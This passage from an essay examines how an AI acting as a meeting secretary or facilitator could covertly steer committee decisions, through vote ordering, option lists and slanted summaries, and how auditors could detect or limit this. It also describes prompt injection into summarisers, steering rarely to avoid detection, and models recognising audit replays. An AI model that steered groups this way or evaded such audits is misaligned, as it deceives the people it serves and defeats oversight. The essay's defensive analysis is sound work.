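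Habermolt offers a more direct example. Delegates' opinions within a debate were more alike when the delegates wrote from their notes alone than when they had first interviewed their users about the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 without interviews and 0.649 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues suspect that the delegates were expressing the model's default view instead of the user's. However, the comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, and users who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. Similar wording also doesn't show which outcome the delegates favored.

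### Small shifts in many committees

A human chair with a slight bias affects one committee. Across a thousand committees with different chairs, these biases differ and mostly cancel out. If the same model serves all thousand, its bias pushes them all in the same direction.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues gives some idea of how small a covert effect might be. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version modified to shift their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, some of those who had used the unmodified version had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

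Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. A finer scale based on three questions showed a small shift. One open conversation moved support by 21 points.

If the 1-point figure is accurate and applies to committees of five whose members would otherwise each have an even chance of backing a proposal, it raises each member's chance from 50 to 51 per cent and the chance of a majority to almost 52 per cent. Among a thousand such committees, about 19 more would pass the proposal. Luck alone typically moves the number that pass it by about 16 in either direction, so even someone with all thousand results might see nothing unusual. Among 100,000 committees, nearly 1,900 more would pass it, far more than luck would explain, but only someone who could pool all the records would see the difference.

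An AI with access to the agenda might have a larger effect than the chatbot did, because the chatbot rarely had a chance to make its case. It raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. A facilitator doesn't have to wait for an opening, since the group has met to discuss the matter and everyone reads the agenda. Changing the order of votes also doesn't require anyone to change their mind. If the order decides the result in 2 out of every 100 committees, an AI that sets it could change up to 20 decisions in a thousand, about as many as in the persuasion example.

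The comparison is less worrying for framing. Participants who had more than twice as many covertly persuasive conversations as others did not shift their views any further, and Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. The effect may be larger when the AI takes part in the decision itself, since a facilitator in the charity experiments seemed to move one charity's share by 5.5 points. But a share of a budget is a different measure from support for a policy, and the evidence for the charity result is weaker.

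Twenty decisions in a thousand may not matter if they concern office furniture. The danger is greater when many committees face the same question, such as which supplier to use or how much to spend on safety. It is greatest when each decision makes the next one easier to steer. For example, if a board let its assistant send out the agenda without the chair's approval, the assistant would have more influence over whether the board ever reconsidered that decision.

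### What would get in the way

Rival agents could offset one another's influence. A delegate working for the other side can spot a missing option, work through the sequence of votes and warn its client. But using models from different companies may not be enough. Delegates that Habermolt's users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions just as similar to one another as those written by the site's own delegates. Rivals need different interests, or at least instructions to look for what the AI doing the steering has left out.

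People who use the same AI repeatedly may also notice the steering, as Eckel and Holt's committees did after a few meetings. In the persuasion experiment, users found even the restrained chatbot slightly more biased than the unmodified version, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that steers its customers therefore risks losing them. This protection is weaker in a committee, where one uneasy member can't switch assistants alone. It also does little for groups that meet only once, and a new version of the model could steer in a way members haven't learned to expect.

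All of these causes do less damage when the decision can be reversed. A group that regrets its choice of supplier can pick another next year, but it can't easily undo a merger. Reversibility helps only if the members can reopen the matter themselves, which the voters in the four-policy example could not do.

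## When is agenda setting manipulation, and can it be detected?

An AI steering a committee through its agenda would be using a power that every chair has. A chair might take urgent items before lunch, or settle a project's budget before asking the committee whether it wants the project. Either habit can change decisions, but few people would call it manipulation. The trustees' AI secretary could arrive at the same agenda by listing motions alphabetically or by choosing an order to get the roof repaired, so the effect on the outcome can't distinguish manipulation from ordinary chairing.

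### Levine and Plott's defence

Levine and Plott, who had steered their own flying club, took up the ethics of agenda influence in a 1977 law-review article, *Agenda Influence and Its Implications*. Their defence comes down to four premises:

1. A group has to follow some procedure, and every procedure involves an agenda.
2. The same members, with the same preferences, can reach different results under different agendas.
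3. A group has no preference of its own, apart from whatever its procedure produces.
4. Nobody can subvert a group's will unless the group has one.

If all four hold, a setter who picks an agenda for the sake of its result has subverted nothing.

The trustees fit this argument well. Whatever they choose, two of the three would prefer something else, so the complaint that a majority wanted a different result applies to every possible result. But Ben can still have a grievance. If the secretary tossed a coin to decide which motion came first, the roof and the caseworker would each have an even chance of winning. A secretary who wants the roof can choose the order that guarantees it, and Ben then loses his even chance of getting his favourite. The secretary, who has no vote, has made a decision that the three trustees agreed to share equally.

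The third premise fails when there is a Condorcet winner. In the variant where Ben prefers the roof to idle money, a majority would choose the roof over either alternative, so a secretary who leaves it off the list overrides a preference that exists before anyone votes. The flying club and the laboratory groups also had Condorcet winners, so the defence is weakest in the cases that Levine and Plott created.

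A defender could reply that beating every rival in a two-way vote is only one standard among several. Suppose three of five members rank the options A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both rivals by three votes to two. But if each member gives 2 points to a first choice and 1 to a second, B wins with 7 points to A's 6. The group's preference depends on how the rankings are counted, as the third premise implies. The reply is fair for groups that have no settled rule. But a committee that has adopted majority voting has largely chosen a standard, and its members would presumably want to know that most of them preferred another option to the one that won.

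The defence is weakest in the four-policy example, where the setter moves the three voters from *z* to *w* even though all of them prefer *z*. The setter has frustrated each voter's individual preference, whether or not the group as a whole has a will.

Levine and Plott allowed one exception, for someone who uses a fiduciary position without disclosing it. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has undertaken to act in others' interests. The wrong is a breach of trust, so it doesn't depend on the group having a will. The exception may cover Levine and Plott themselves, depending on what the club's members expected when they asked for an orderly way to decide.

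### Disclosure and neutrality

The exception combines two ideas, and either can apply without the other. The first is disclosure, or whether the members would still go along with the agenda if the setter told them the real reason for it. Immanuel Kant proposed a general version of this test in 1795, when he argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. The second is neutrality, or whether the setter had a duty to the group not to take sides.

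| Case | Would the agenda survive disclosure? | Did the setter owe neutrality? |
|---|---|---|
| The secretary lists motions alphabetically | Probably | Yes |
| The secretary puts the caseworker first to get the roof | No | Yes |
| Morris, if he planned the reordering of 17 July 1787 | No | No |
| The setter takes strategic voters from *z* to *w* | Yes | Depends on the role |

If disclosure were the only test, most of politics would count as manipulation. Morris could hardly have told the Convention that he wanted to remove the ban on re-election so that election by the legislature would look dangerous. But everyone knew he was a partisan, and the other delegates were free to plot against him.

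The last row shows the opposite weakness. The strategic voters in that example know what the setter wants and can foresee every proposal, yet they still end up with *w*, so telling them the plan would change nothing. Their problem is that only the setter can make motions, which a disclosure test doesn't address.

Neutrality alone is also too crude a test for manipulation. A facilitator who says "I'd like to take the roof first, because I think you have underrated it, but tell me if you object" is no longer neutral but isn't deceiving anyone.

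A usable definition needs both tests. An agenda setter manipulates a group if they owe it neutrality, choose the agenda to get a particular outcome, and rely on members not knowing the reason. On this definition, the alphabetical secretary steers but doesn't manipulate, although the trustees would still do well to change the habit. Morris's conduct counts as tactics rather than manipulation. Openly leading the voters to *w* is an abuse of power if the setter owed them anything, but it doesn't rely on their ignorance. Laws that ban manipulative AI, such as the EU's AI Act, use a different standard, based partly on whether anyone suffers significant harm.

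Whether an AI's agenda setting is manipulation depends more on its role than on its abilities. A facilitator or secretary owes neutrality to the whole group. A delegate owes its duty to its client and doesn't have to be neutral, provided the others know whom it represents. It can still manipulate that client, for instance by reporting the debate so that its own preferred compromise looks like the only one left.

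The definition also mentions a purpose, which is hard to apply when a language model sets the agenda, because nobody can yet read a model's purposes reliably. But people can often find out whether the agenda would have been different if its outcome had favoured someone else. If an assistant puts the caseworker first only when that order helps the roof, and puts the roof first when the trustees' rankings change so that the reverse order helps the roof, then it is choosing the order based on the outcome. An assistant that lists options alphabetically would produce the same order both times.

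### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have published documents on how their models should behave, and both documents address hidden agendas. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's February 2025 announcement of an earlier edition, lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among the ways a model should help people make their own decisions. That edition barred models from steering users in pursuit of aims of their own, and it counted selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. It also treated deliberately withholding important context as a form of lying.

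The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it has reorganised the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the honesty value requires a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that hid its reason for putting votes in a particular order would fall short on both values.

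Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two most recent editions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He picks out two rules that bear on committees. The first is that a model must not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action, which seems to cover an assistant that is told to stay neutral but steers the outcome through the order of business. The second is that a model may help people reflect but must not treat its forecast of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A facilitator that closes a debate because it can predict the vote is doing something close to that.

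These rules apply even when the AI means well. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. An AI secretary that arranged a charity's agenda to favor hiring a caseworker, because it judged that to be the better use of the money, would break the rules even if its judgment was correct.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that Claude should avoid deceptive actions, including creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, and should not pursue hidden agendas. It also includes a version of the disclosure test, telling Claude that if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic's reason for holding an AI to a higher standard than most people hold themselves is that people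 need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as AIs become more capable and influential, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

These norms fit summaries better than votes. A summary with the phrase "just $8,900" creates an impression that a reader can check for accuracy, but the order of two motions makes no claim to check. One could argue that a tidy sequence of votes gives members the false impression that they have compared all the options, but that stretches a rule about honesty to cover a question of fair procedure.

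The norms also don't settle whom an assistant should serve when its users disagree. OpenAI ranks its own instructions above developers' and developers' above users', but committee members who want different things are all users. Developers can also customise a model within limits, so a company that builds a meeting assistant has some say over what it favours. Even a harmless instruction can go wrong. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) lists the risk that an assistant misunderstands its task, such as by deleting all a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop. An assistant told to get a committee through its business on time might similarly leave out whatever members would argue about.

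A published norm describes the behavior a developer is aiming for, so a committee that wants to know how its own assistant actually behaves has to check. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, argued covertly against users' views when Velez and colleagues told it to.

### Why reading the record isn't enough

Checking what the AI wrote for errors can fail to detect manipulation, because a manipulative text may contain no errors. Most of the slanted summaries in JANUS left nothing out, and the agenda of the trustees' meeting contains no factual claims apart from the names of two motions.

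People don't seem to be suspicious of agendas either. Levine and Plott report that none of their participants questioned whether the agenda looked natural, although the order of the questions had kept several groups from choosing the option that a majority preferred. Members' satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether they were manipulated, because in the charity experiments their ratings barely changed when the allocation of money did.

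A single decision can't show whether the agenda setter steered the group. If three options are equally likely to win, the setter's favourite wins one time in three without any steering. An alphabetical habit, an instruction from the operator, a scheme of the model's own, or luck could each explain the roof repair. An auditor can learn more by comparing the decision with something else, such as the source documents, the members' private views, or the outcome under another agenda.

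### Auditing a summary against its sources

A summary can be checked for manipulation by comparing it with the documents it summarizes. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that makes this comparison one fact at a time. The system relies on a theory from communication research that people mostly deceive by mishandling true information in four ways: omitting or burying it, distorting it, changing the subject, or blurring it with vague language.

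The first agent splits the source material into single facts and gives each a weight from 1 (background) to 3 (the reader's conclusion depends on it). A second agent compares every fact with the text being audited and gives the fact a score for each of the four kinds of manipulation (0 for none, 0.33 for low, 0.66 for moderate and 1 for high). DECOR averages the four scores for each fact, then takes the weighted average over all the facts to produce an index from 0 to 1.

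Suppose an assistant is summarising three facts about the caseworker's post. It omits that the legacy would pay for only one year (weight 3), describes the recruitment problems vaguely (weight 2) and reports the office address correctly (weight 1). The omission scores 1 on the first kind of manipulation and 0 on the other three, an average of 0.25. The vague description scores 0.66 on the last kind and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.165. The correct address scores 0 throughout. The index is the weighted average of these scores, (3 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.165 + 1 × 0) ÷ 6, or 0.18.

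That looks low for a summary that hides the most important fact in the file. It is low because it averages four scores, and a fact that the assistant left out can't also be distorted or blurred. Cai and colleagues also tested a version that takes the worst of the four scores instead, which would give the same summary 0.72. Either way, the breakdown by fact is more useful to a committee than the total, because members can use it to find which line of which document to read.

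To test DECOR, Cai and colleagues used 600 scenarios that push a model to deceive, such as by pressuring a financial adviser to misrepresent risk. Two specialists independently labelled DeepSeek-R1's answers and mostly agreed. The researchers also used 47 longer conversations from a second benchmark. DECOR identified deception better than five other methods that use only text, including asking a strong model whether an answer is deceptive. It also worked on 15 models from several companies.

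Scenarios like these are cruder than most committee papers. In one example, a college with low enrolment and no elite partnerships promotes itself by talking about mentorship instead of enrolment and not mentioning partnerships. The insurance summary in JANUS left out nothing of that kind. If all six facts had equal weight, and the auditing agent gave "just $8,900" a low score for vague or loaded language but found no problem with the other five, the index would be about 0.014. DECOR also scores each fact separately, so it would detect a change in their order only if the change buried one of them.

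The audit doesn't try to judge intent, which Cai and colleagues regard as unobservable from text. It needs the original documents and an auditor that doesn't share the summariser's bias. If the assistant that wrote the summary also chose which documents to circulate, the audit will miss anything that appears only in documents the assistant left out.

True statements can mislead AI agents as well as people, as Hu, He and colleagues found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026). A monitor that checked whether the evidence directly supported a claim improved the agents' accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

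### Comparing the outcome with private ballots

To check the order of votes, an auditor needs to know what the members wanted. Each member can rank all the options privately before the meeting, ideally before reading any summary, and give the ranking to someone other than the assistant. Anyone with the rankings can then work out which option in each pair a majority prefers, including pairs the committee never voted on.

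Suppose two of five members rank the options A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. Only one member puts B first, but B beats both A and C by three to two. If the committee chooses A, something between the ballots and the decision affected the result. The assistant may have left B off the list or bundled it with something unpopular, or a member may have made a good speech for A, which is a legitimate way to change the outcome. Comparing the ballots with the result can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does identify a decision worth examining, and the minutes may show what happened.

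If the ballots instead reveal a majority cycle, the auditor can calculate the outcome of every possible order and check whether the assistant chose one of the few that led to its favourite. Judging by the real rankings that Bredereck and colleagues examined, cycles will be rare when there are few options, so the ballots should usually provide a clear benchmark.

The method has some weaknesses. Members who expect an audit might misreport their rankings to discredit a result they dislike. An option nobody thought of won't appear on the ballot unless there is space to write it in. And if members rank the options after reading a slanted summary, the slant will affect both the ballots and the outcome, so the two will match.

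### Roll rates

Political scientists can't see how members of Congress privately rank the options, so they study agenda control in legislatures by counting *rolls*. A bill rolls a party when it passes even though most of that party's members voted against it, and the party's roll rate is the share of passed bills that roll it. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins showed that bills in the US House of Representatives very rarely roll the majority party and roll the minority party far more often. They took this as evidence that majority leaders prevent votes on bills that would split their party.

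A company could apply the same measure to a meeting assistant by counting how often a committee that uses it decides against the known interests of the assistant's operator. For example, if a software firm supplies the assistant and a client's committee makes forty decisions affecting the firm over three years, all in the firm's favour, the pattern is worth investigating.

But it would not be proof. Keith Krehbiel pointed out in 2007 that the majority party would have a low roll rate even in a legislature where parties controlled nothing, because the member in the political middle usually belongs to the majority and little passes without that member's support. Likewise, the client may have liked the firm's products and would have chosen them with a human secretary too. We can't learn anything from forty favourable decisions without knowing how many there would have been without the assistant.

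A roll rate also counts only motions that came to a vote. Agenda power works largely by keeping motions from reaching a vote, so roll rates are only indirect evidence of it. And a roll rate can't be calculated for an assistant whose leanings nobody knows, because there is no way to tell which outcomes went against them.

### Drawing the order by lot

The cleanest way to find out what would have happened without the setter is to remove the setter's choice from some decisions. For each decision, a committee can choose at random whether the assistant orders the options or the order is drawn by lot. If the operator's favourite wins more often when the assistant chooses the order, the assistant's ordering is helping that option. Fischbacher and Schudy used this comparison on human chairs.

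The difficulty is the number of decisions it takes. Suppose a committee regularly chooses among three options, and the operator's favourite would win a third of the time without steering. An auditor wants a test that wrongly accuses a neutral assistant no more than 5 per cent of the time, and catches one that steers 80 per cent of the time. Because the auditor cares only about a rise in the success rate, the test is one-sided. If *p*₀ is the normal success rate and *p*₁ the rate with steering, the number of independent decisions needed is roughly

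*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false accusations, and 0.842 comes from the 80 per cent chance of detection. For a setter who raises the success rate from 33.3 to 50 per cent, the two terms in the numerator are about 0.775 and 0.421. Dividing their sum by 0.167, the difference between the two rates, gives about 7.2, and squaring that gives about 52 decisions. Over 52 decisions, the favourite would win about 17 times by chance, and the auditor would become suspicious at around 23 wins.

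The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed. The first column of numbers below assumes that the auditor already knows the normal success rate, and the second assumes that the auditor must estimate it from an equal number of decisions with a random order.

| Success rate with steering | Decisions needed, normal rate known | Decisions needed in total, normal rate estimated |
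|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 52 | about 215 |
| 38.3% | about 560 | about 2,270 |
| 35.3% | about 3,470 | about 13,900 |

Even if it knew the normal rate, a board that takes one contested decision a month would need more than four years to detect the largest of these effects, and 47 years to detect a rise of 5 points. It would have replaced the assistant by then, so in practice a single committee can catch only very large steering effects this way.

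The company that supplies the assistant to a thousand committees, or a regulator with access to the same records, could collect 560 decisions in a month. But the formula assumes that the decisions are independent. If all thousand committees choose among the same three suppliers in the week that one of them suffers a data breach, their decisions will be correlated, and a thousand results may provide little more information than a few dozen.

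A setter can also hide by steering rarely. If it intervenes in one decision out of twenty and always succeeds, its overall success rate rises only from 33.3 to 36.7 per cent, which takes about 1,250 decisions to detect. An auditor who knew which decisions the setter cared about could detect the steering with far fewer. Three wins out of three on those would be significant at the 5 per cent level, because chance alone would produce them only once in 27 times. It therefore makes sense to list in advance the decisions that matter most to the operator, and to check those first.

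### False alarms

Even with a 5 per cent limit on false positives, most accusations can be false if an auditor tests many assistants and few of them steer. Suppose ten assistants in a thousand steer, and each assistant has enough decisions on record for the test to work as designed. The test catches eight of the ten but also flags about 50 of the 990 neutral ones, so about six in seven accusations are false.

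False alarms rise again if the auditor doesn't know what the assistant might favour and tests for every possibility. With twenty possible favourites and an independent test for each, a neutral assistant has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one. Checking the figures after every meeting and stopping as soon as they look bad also raises the number of false alarms.

A stricter limit reduces false accusations. If the test may flag only one neutral assistant in a thousand, the same audit catches eight that steer and wrongly flags about one that doesn't. But the test then needs a longer record, about 127 decisions instead of 52 for the largest effect in the table.

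Even a correct alarm shows only that the assistant steers the group, not that it manipulates it. The assistant might always put its operator's product last because it sorts options by date of entry. Under the definition above, that is no more manipulation than the alphabetical list was. Someone deciding whether to correct a setting or end a contract will want to know whether the steering is manipulation.

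### Replaying a meeting of AI agents

If a group is made up of AI agents, an auditor with saved copies of them can restart their meeting from the same point as often as necessary, which isn't possible with a human committee.

Suppose a coordinator put ten agents' plans to a series of votes, and plan 7 won. An auditor reruns the votes a hundred times in random order. If plan 7 wins ninety times, the coordinator's order hardly mattered. If it wins eight times, and almost always when it comes last, the order was decisive, and the auditor will want to know why the coordinator put it last. The auditor also needs to rerun each order with small changes in wording, because changing a single word can change an AI committee's decision, as experiments by Shimao and Khern-am-nuai showed.

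The auditor can then test for purpose by changing who benefits, which comes closer than any of the other methods to separating manipulation from mere steering. If the coordinator's instructions mention that its operator sells plan 7, the auditor can do a second set of runs in which the instructions say the operator sells plan 3 instead, with everything else unchanged. If the coordinator now puts plan 3 last, it is following the operator's interest. If it still puts plan 7 last, it has some other reason, perhaps the order in which the files arrived.

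Rerunning one meeting a thousand times can show precisely that the order decided that vote, but not whether the coordinator does the same in other meetings. The auditor also needs the agents exactly as they were, with the same notes, instructions and model versions. Simulations are a poor substitute for human members, because even those that Park and colleagues built from long interviews get too many answers wrong to reproduce a three-to-two vote reliably.

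Another weakness of replays is that the coordinator might recognise them. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) used interviews with experts to examine how auditing AI systems might get harder.

A model may behave differently if it suspects a test. In that case, a clean replay shows only how the coordinator orders plans when it thinks someone is checking, and a change as neat as moving the operator's product from one plan to another might reveal the test. Replays built from real meeting records, with the original clutter left in, should be harder to recognise. Drawing lots during real meetings avoids the problem almost entirely because the decisions count, but the auditor must again wait for several hundred meetings.

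## Which procedures and rules limit it?

An auditor may need to review years of decisions to catch an assistant that steers them, so most committees will do better to restrict what the assistant can do than to rely on audits. Every restriction has drawbacks, and some weaken one of an agenda setter's means of influence but strengthen another.

### Drawing the order by lot

A lottery that helps an auditor test an assistant also protects the committee during the test. In the four-policy example, the setter wanted *w*, which all three voters like less than the default, *z*. Suppose the lottery decides the order in which the committee votes on *w*, *x* and *y*, and each proposal that passes becomes the new default.

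| Order drawn | Result if voters are sincere | Result if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| *w*, *x*, *y* | *y* | *x* |
| *w*, *y*, *x* | *x* | *z* |
| *x*, *w*, *y* | *y* | *x* |
| *x*, *y*, *w* | *y* | *y* |
| *y*, *w*, *x* | *x* | *z* |
| *y*, *x*, *w* | *w* | *y* |

A setter who chooses the order can get sincere voters to pick *w* every time. Drawing the order at random cuts that to one time in six. Voters who know the order in advance and look ahead never end up with *w*. A random draw is neutral, but one order in six still leads sincere voters to a policy that they all like less than the one they started with.

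The assistant must not control the draw. If it could secretly discard one unfavourable draw and draw again, the chance of *w* would rise from 17 to 31 per cent. If there are six possible orders, a member can roll a die at the meeting once the list of options is final.

Drawing the order of questions at random doesn't always work, since a board can't sensibly pick a builder before deciding whether to build. A random order also doesn't change which options are on the list. The school board that Romer and Rosenthal described puts a single budget to the voters, so there is no order to randomize.

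### Fixing the agenda in advance

A rule that settles the agenda before the first vote takes away the setter's real-time control. In the four-policy example, the setter can then get only *x* from strategic voters instead of *w*. The rule does not protect sincere voters, who will follow a published list of *y*, *x* and *w* as readily as an improvised one. It can even help the setter, as in the second example from Ali and colleagues, where a majority accepts *w* only because the published list makes *y* a credible threat. The rule is therefore much safer if someone other than the setter arranges the list.

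A fixed list also leaves no room for a compromise that someone thinks of during the debate, such as the electoral college in 1787.

A simpler rule is to add a final vote between the committee's choice and the default it started from. In the four-policy example, the default *z* would defeat both *w* and *x* in that vote, so the best the setter can get is *y*, even with real-time control and whether or not the voters look ahead. The rule also helps the three voters with £30 each. The setter needs two of them to prefer the final division to the original one, so each of those two must end up with at least £30.01. The setter can then keep at most £29.98, compared with £89.97 without the rule.

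The final vote favours the status quo, but the order of the earlier votes can still change the outcome. If the trustees' secretary put the caseworker first to get the roof repaired, the roof would now lose to the reserve in the last vote, and the charity would keep its money. With the roof first, the charity would still hire the caseworker. The rule wouldn't restrain the school board either, because its budget of 79 beats the default of 20 in a direct vote.

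### Letting members change the agenda

The school board's voters need the right to make their own proposals, such as a budget of 50. The same right would let the voters who ended up with *w* return to *z*.

Letting members vote on the order of business is only a limited safeguard. Suppose the three trustees know each other's rankings and vote on which item to take first, expecting sincere votes after that. The order they choose will decide between the caseworker and the roof. Ana and Chloe prefer the roof, so they vote to take the caseworker first, which gets the roof repaired. This usefully takes control away from the secretary. But if someone also proposes closing the meeting without a decision, the three possible agendas lead to the three original outcomes, and the vote on the agenda has the same majority cycle.

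Open agendas take time, and they let any member steer the outcome by submitting motions. An AI delegate could submit forty well-drafted motions and leave everyone else too tired to read them. Limiting each member to one motion, or requiring another person to second each motion, would prevent most of that. Judging by Fiorina and Plott's committee experiments, decisions made this way are unlikely to end up far from the center of the members' preferences.

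### Notice periods and quorums

A notice period stops the setter from springing an issue on the group. It gives members time to read the documents, work out what outcome the votes would lead to and arrange to attend. It also makes bundling harder, because a board told a week ahead that the project office is back on the agenda has time to ask why. However, a notice period delays decisions, and some can't wait a week.

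Requiring advance notice of agenda items can conflict with members' right to amend proposals. If members may vote only on what the notice lists, whoever writes the notice becomes the only one who can make proposals. A group can avoid this by allowing amendments on any listed subject and holding new subjects over to the next meeting.

A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, limits what a setter can gain by choosing the date or by reminding only some members. In the club of 100, a motion passed by 28 votes to 24 although 60 members opposed it. A quorum of 60 would have prevented the vote. But a quorum gives the losing side a reason to leave. With a quorum of 50, three of the 24 opponents could block the motion by walking out.

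The club could instead require a majority of those voting and support from at least a third of all members. The motion would then fail with 28 votes in favour, and opponents would gain nothing by leaving. But both rules help a setter who prefers the default, who can now win by picking a date when few people can come.

### Straw votes and second thoughts

Straw votes help members who don't know what the others want. The one group that resisted Levine and Plott's agendas had held a straw vote on the later steps. But a straw vote also reveals members' rankings to the chair, who needs them to control the outcome by choosing each proposal as the meeting goes along. Information alone doesn't protect voters from this real-time control, as the four-policy example showed. It is therefore sensible to fix the agenda before holding the straw vote. Members should write down their answers before anyone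 speaks, or the first few opinions may sway the other members.

A right to reopen decisions should also weaken an agenda setter with real-time control, who does best when everyone knows which vote is last. The drawback is that when there is a majority cycle, some majority always wants to reopen the matter, and an AI delegate can keep proposing this at every meeting.

*Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual of meeting procedure, generally lets only members who voted with the winning side move to reconsider. Voters 1 and 3 could still use this rule to get out of the four-policy trap, since they passed the last motion and both prefer *z* to the result. For a decision the group can't reverse, such as a merger, the right to reconsider helps only if there is a delay before the decision takes effect.

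### Counting rankings instead of holding a series of votes

A committee doesn't need an order of votes if its members rank all the options at once. In a *Borda count*, each option gets points for its place in each member's ranking. With four options, a first choice is worth 3 points, a second choice 2, a third 1 and a last choice 0.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
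| *z* | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| *y* | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| *x* | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| *w* | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Policy *z* wins however the assistant presents the options, as long as the presentation doesn't change anyone's ranking. The assistant should still shuffle the list for each voter, because people may favour the option listed first.

The assistant can still choose which options to include. If it leaves out *w*, which nobody prefers to *z*, each of the other three policies gets 3 points, with 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second. An alphabetical tie-break would choose *x*, so an assistant that wanted *x* could get it by dropping an option that had no chance of winning.

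Adding an option can also change the result. Suppose the assistant restores *w* and adds *v*, a slightly worse version of *y* that every voter ranks just below *y*. With five options, a first choice is worth 4 points. Policy *y* now wins with 8 points, followed by *z* with 7, *x* with 6, *v* with 5 and *w* with 4. Adding *v* pushes *z* down in the rankings of voters 2 and 3, who prefer *y* to *z*, but not in voter 1's. Nobody would have a reason to propose *v* in a series of two-way votes between the other policies.

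Voters can also manipulate the count. With the original four policies, voter 2 could rank *y* first and *z* last instead of giving her true ranking of *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*. That would give *y* 6 points and *z* 5, so she would get her second choice instead of her third. A committee that wants ranked ballots and wants any Condorcet winner to win can use a rule like Habermolt's. The committee would still need a way to settle a cycle, and the winner would still depend on the list of options.

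### Procedures and lobbyists

Anesi and Yu (2025) prove in *No Way Out* that if a committee found a procedure no agenda setter could exploit, special interests would then have another way to influence its decisions. They study committees that repeatedly choose among the same policies, voting on two alternatives at a time and looking ahead within each meeting. Members learn about a policy by trying it, and each trial teaches them only about that policy.

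Suppose a committee chooses a software supplier every year. Without interference, it would pick supplier B in the first year, learn from the experience, and then pick supplier A twice. If A gets itself chosen in the first year instead, perhaps by offering a free trial, the committee might be disappointed with A and move on to C and then D, so that A gets one year instead of two.

The interference can't backfire if the agenda never matters, which requires a Condorcet winner every year, whatever the members have learned. B was the Condorcet winner at the start, and the committee learns nothing about B, C or D from a year with A. B therefore still beats every other untried supplier, so the committee must choose A or B in the second year. If it chooses A, A already has its two years. If it chooses B, it has tried A and B once each by the third year, as it would have without the interference,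 and it picks A, which gives A its second year.

Anesi and Yu prove this for any number of policies and periods, and for uncertain results. In every procedure that is immune to agenda manipulation, a group that pushes its policy in one period never lowers the expected number of times the committee adopts it. They conclude that no such institution is safe from both kinds of influence.

The theorem concerns how much a lobbyist who can make a push gains from it, and a committee can still make pushing harder, for example by refusing free trials or testing two suppliers side by side. Leaving the agenda open to manipulation would be a poor defence, since it only makes some pushes risky. The model doesn't cover Borda counts, which are not a series of two-way votes. A committee with a well-protected agenda still needs rules on conflicts of interest, particularly if an AI from one of the suppliers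 helps with its work.

### Separating the process from the advocates

A committee can also keep the AI that runs the meeting separate from any AI that argues for an outcome, so that no AI with a client controls the agenda. The committee could go further and hide who benefits from each option. An assistant that sees three bids labelled 1, 2 and 3 can't favour its operator's bid unless it recognises the content.

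This costs more than using one assistant for everything, and an assistant that has to stay neutral can't warn members that they are about to make a mistake. The two systems may also be less independent than they look. They may share the same leanings if they run on the same model, or the same interests if they come from the same company.

Advocates can also influence the process AI through the text it reads. A delegate might end a submission with a sentence telling the summariser to treat that submission as the agreed position. This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in material that a model is only supposed to process. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated such attacks on AI systems that draft consensus statements, using data from a 2023 UK deliberation experiment. The attacks aimed to amplify some views, suppress others or redirect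 the consensus, and their success depended on the balance of opinion and the rhetoric used. Gudiño-Rosero also tested a defence that combines a detector for injected instructions, a structured record of people's opinions and further training of the model.

Committees will probably need something similar wherever delegates can write to the facilitator. A person should also be able to compare each submission with what the facilitator produced from it.

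### Logs, instructions and approval

A committee that lets an AI set its agenda can ask for a record of the options the AI considered and rejected. If a system like the Habermas Machine shows members only a few of its drafts, a log of the rest lets them check whether it dropped one they would have preferred. A log is less informative about the order of items, because an assistant may settle on an order without writing down any alternatives, and its stated reason may not be the real one. The surrounding software should therefore keep the log instead of the assistant, and the log should include what information the assistant had about members' views when it chose. This log will contain things people said in confidence, so someone has to decide who may read it.

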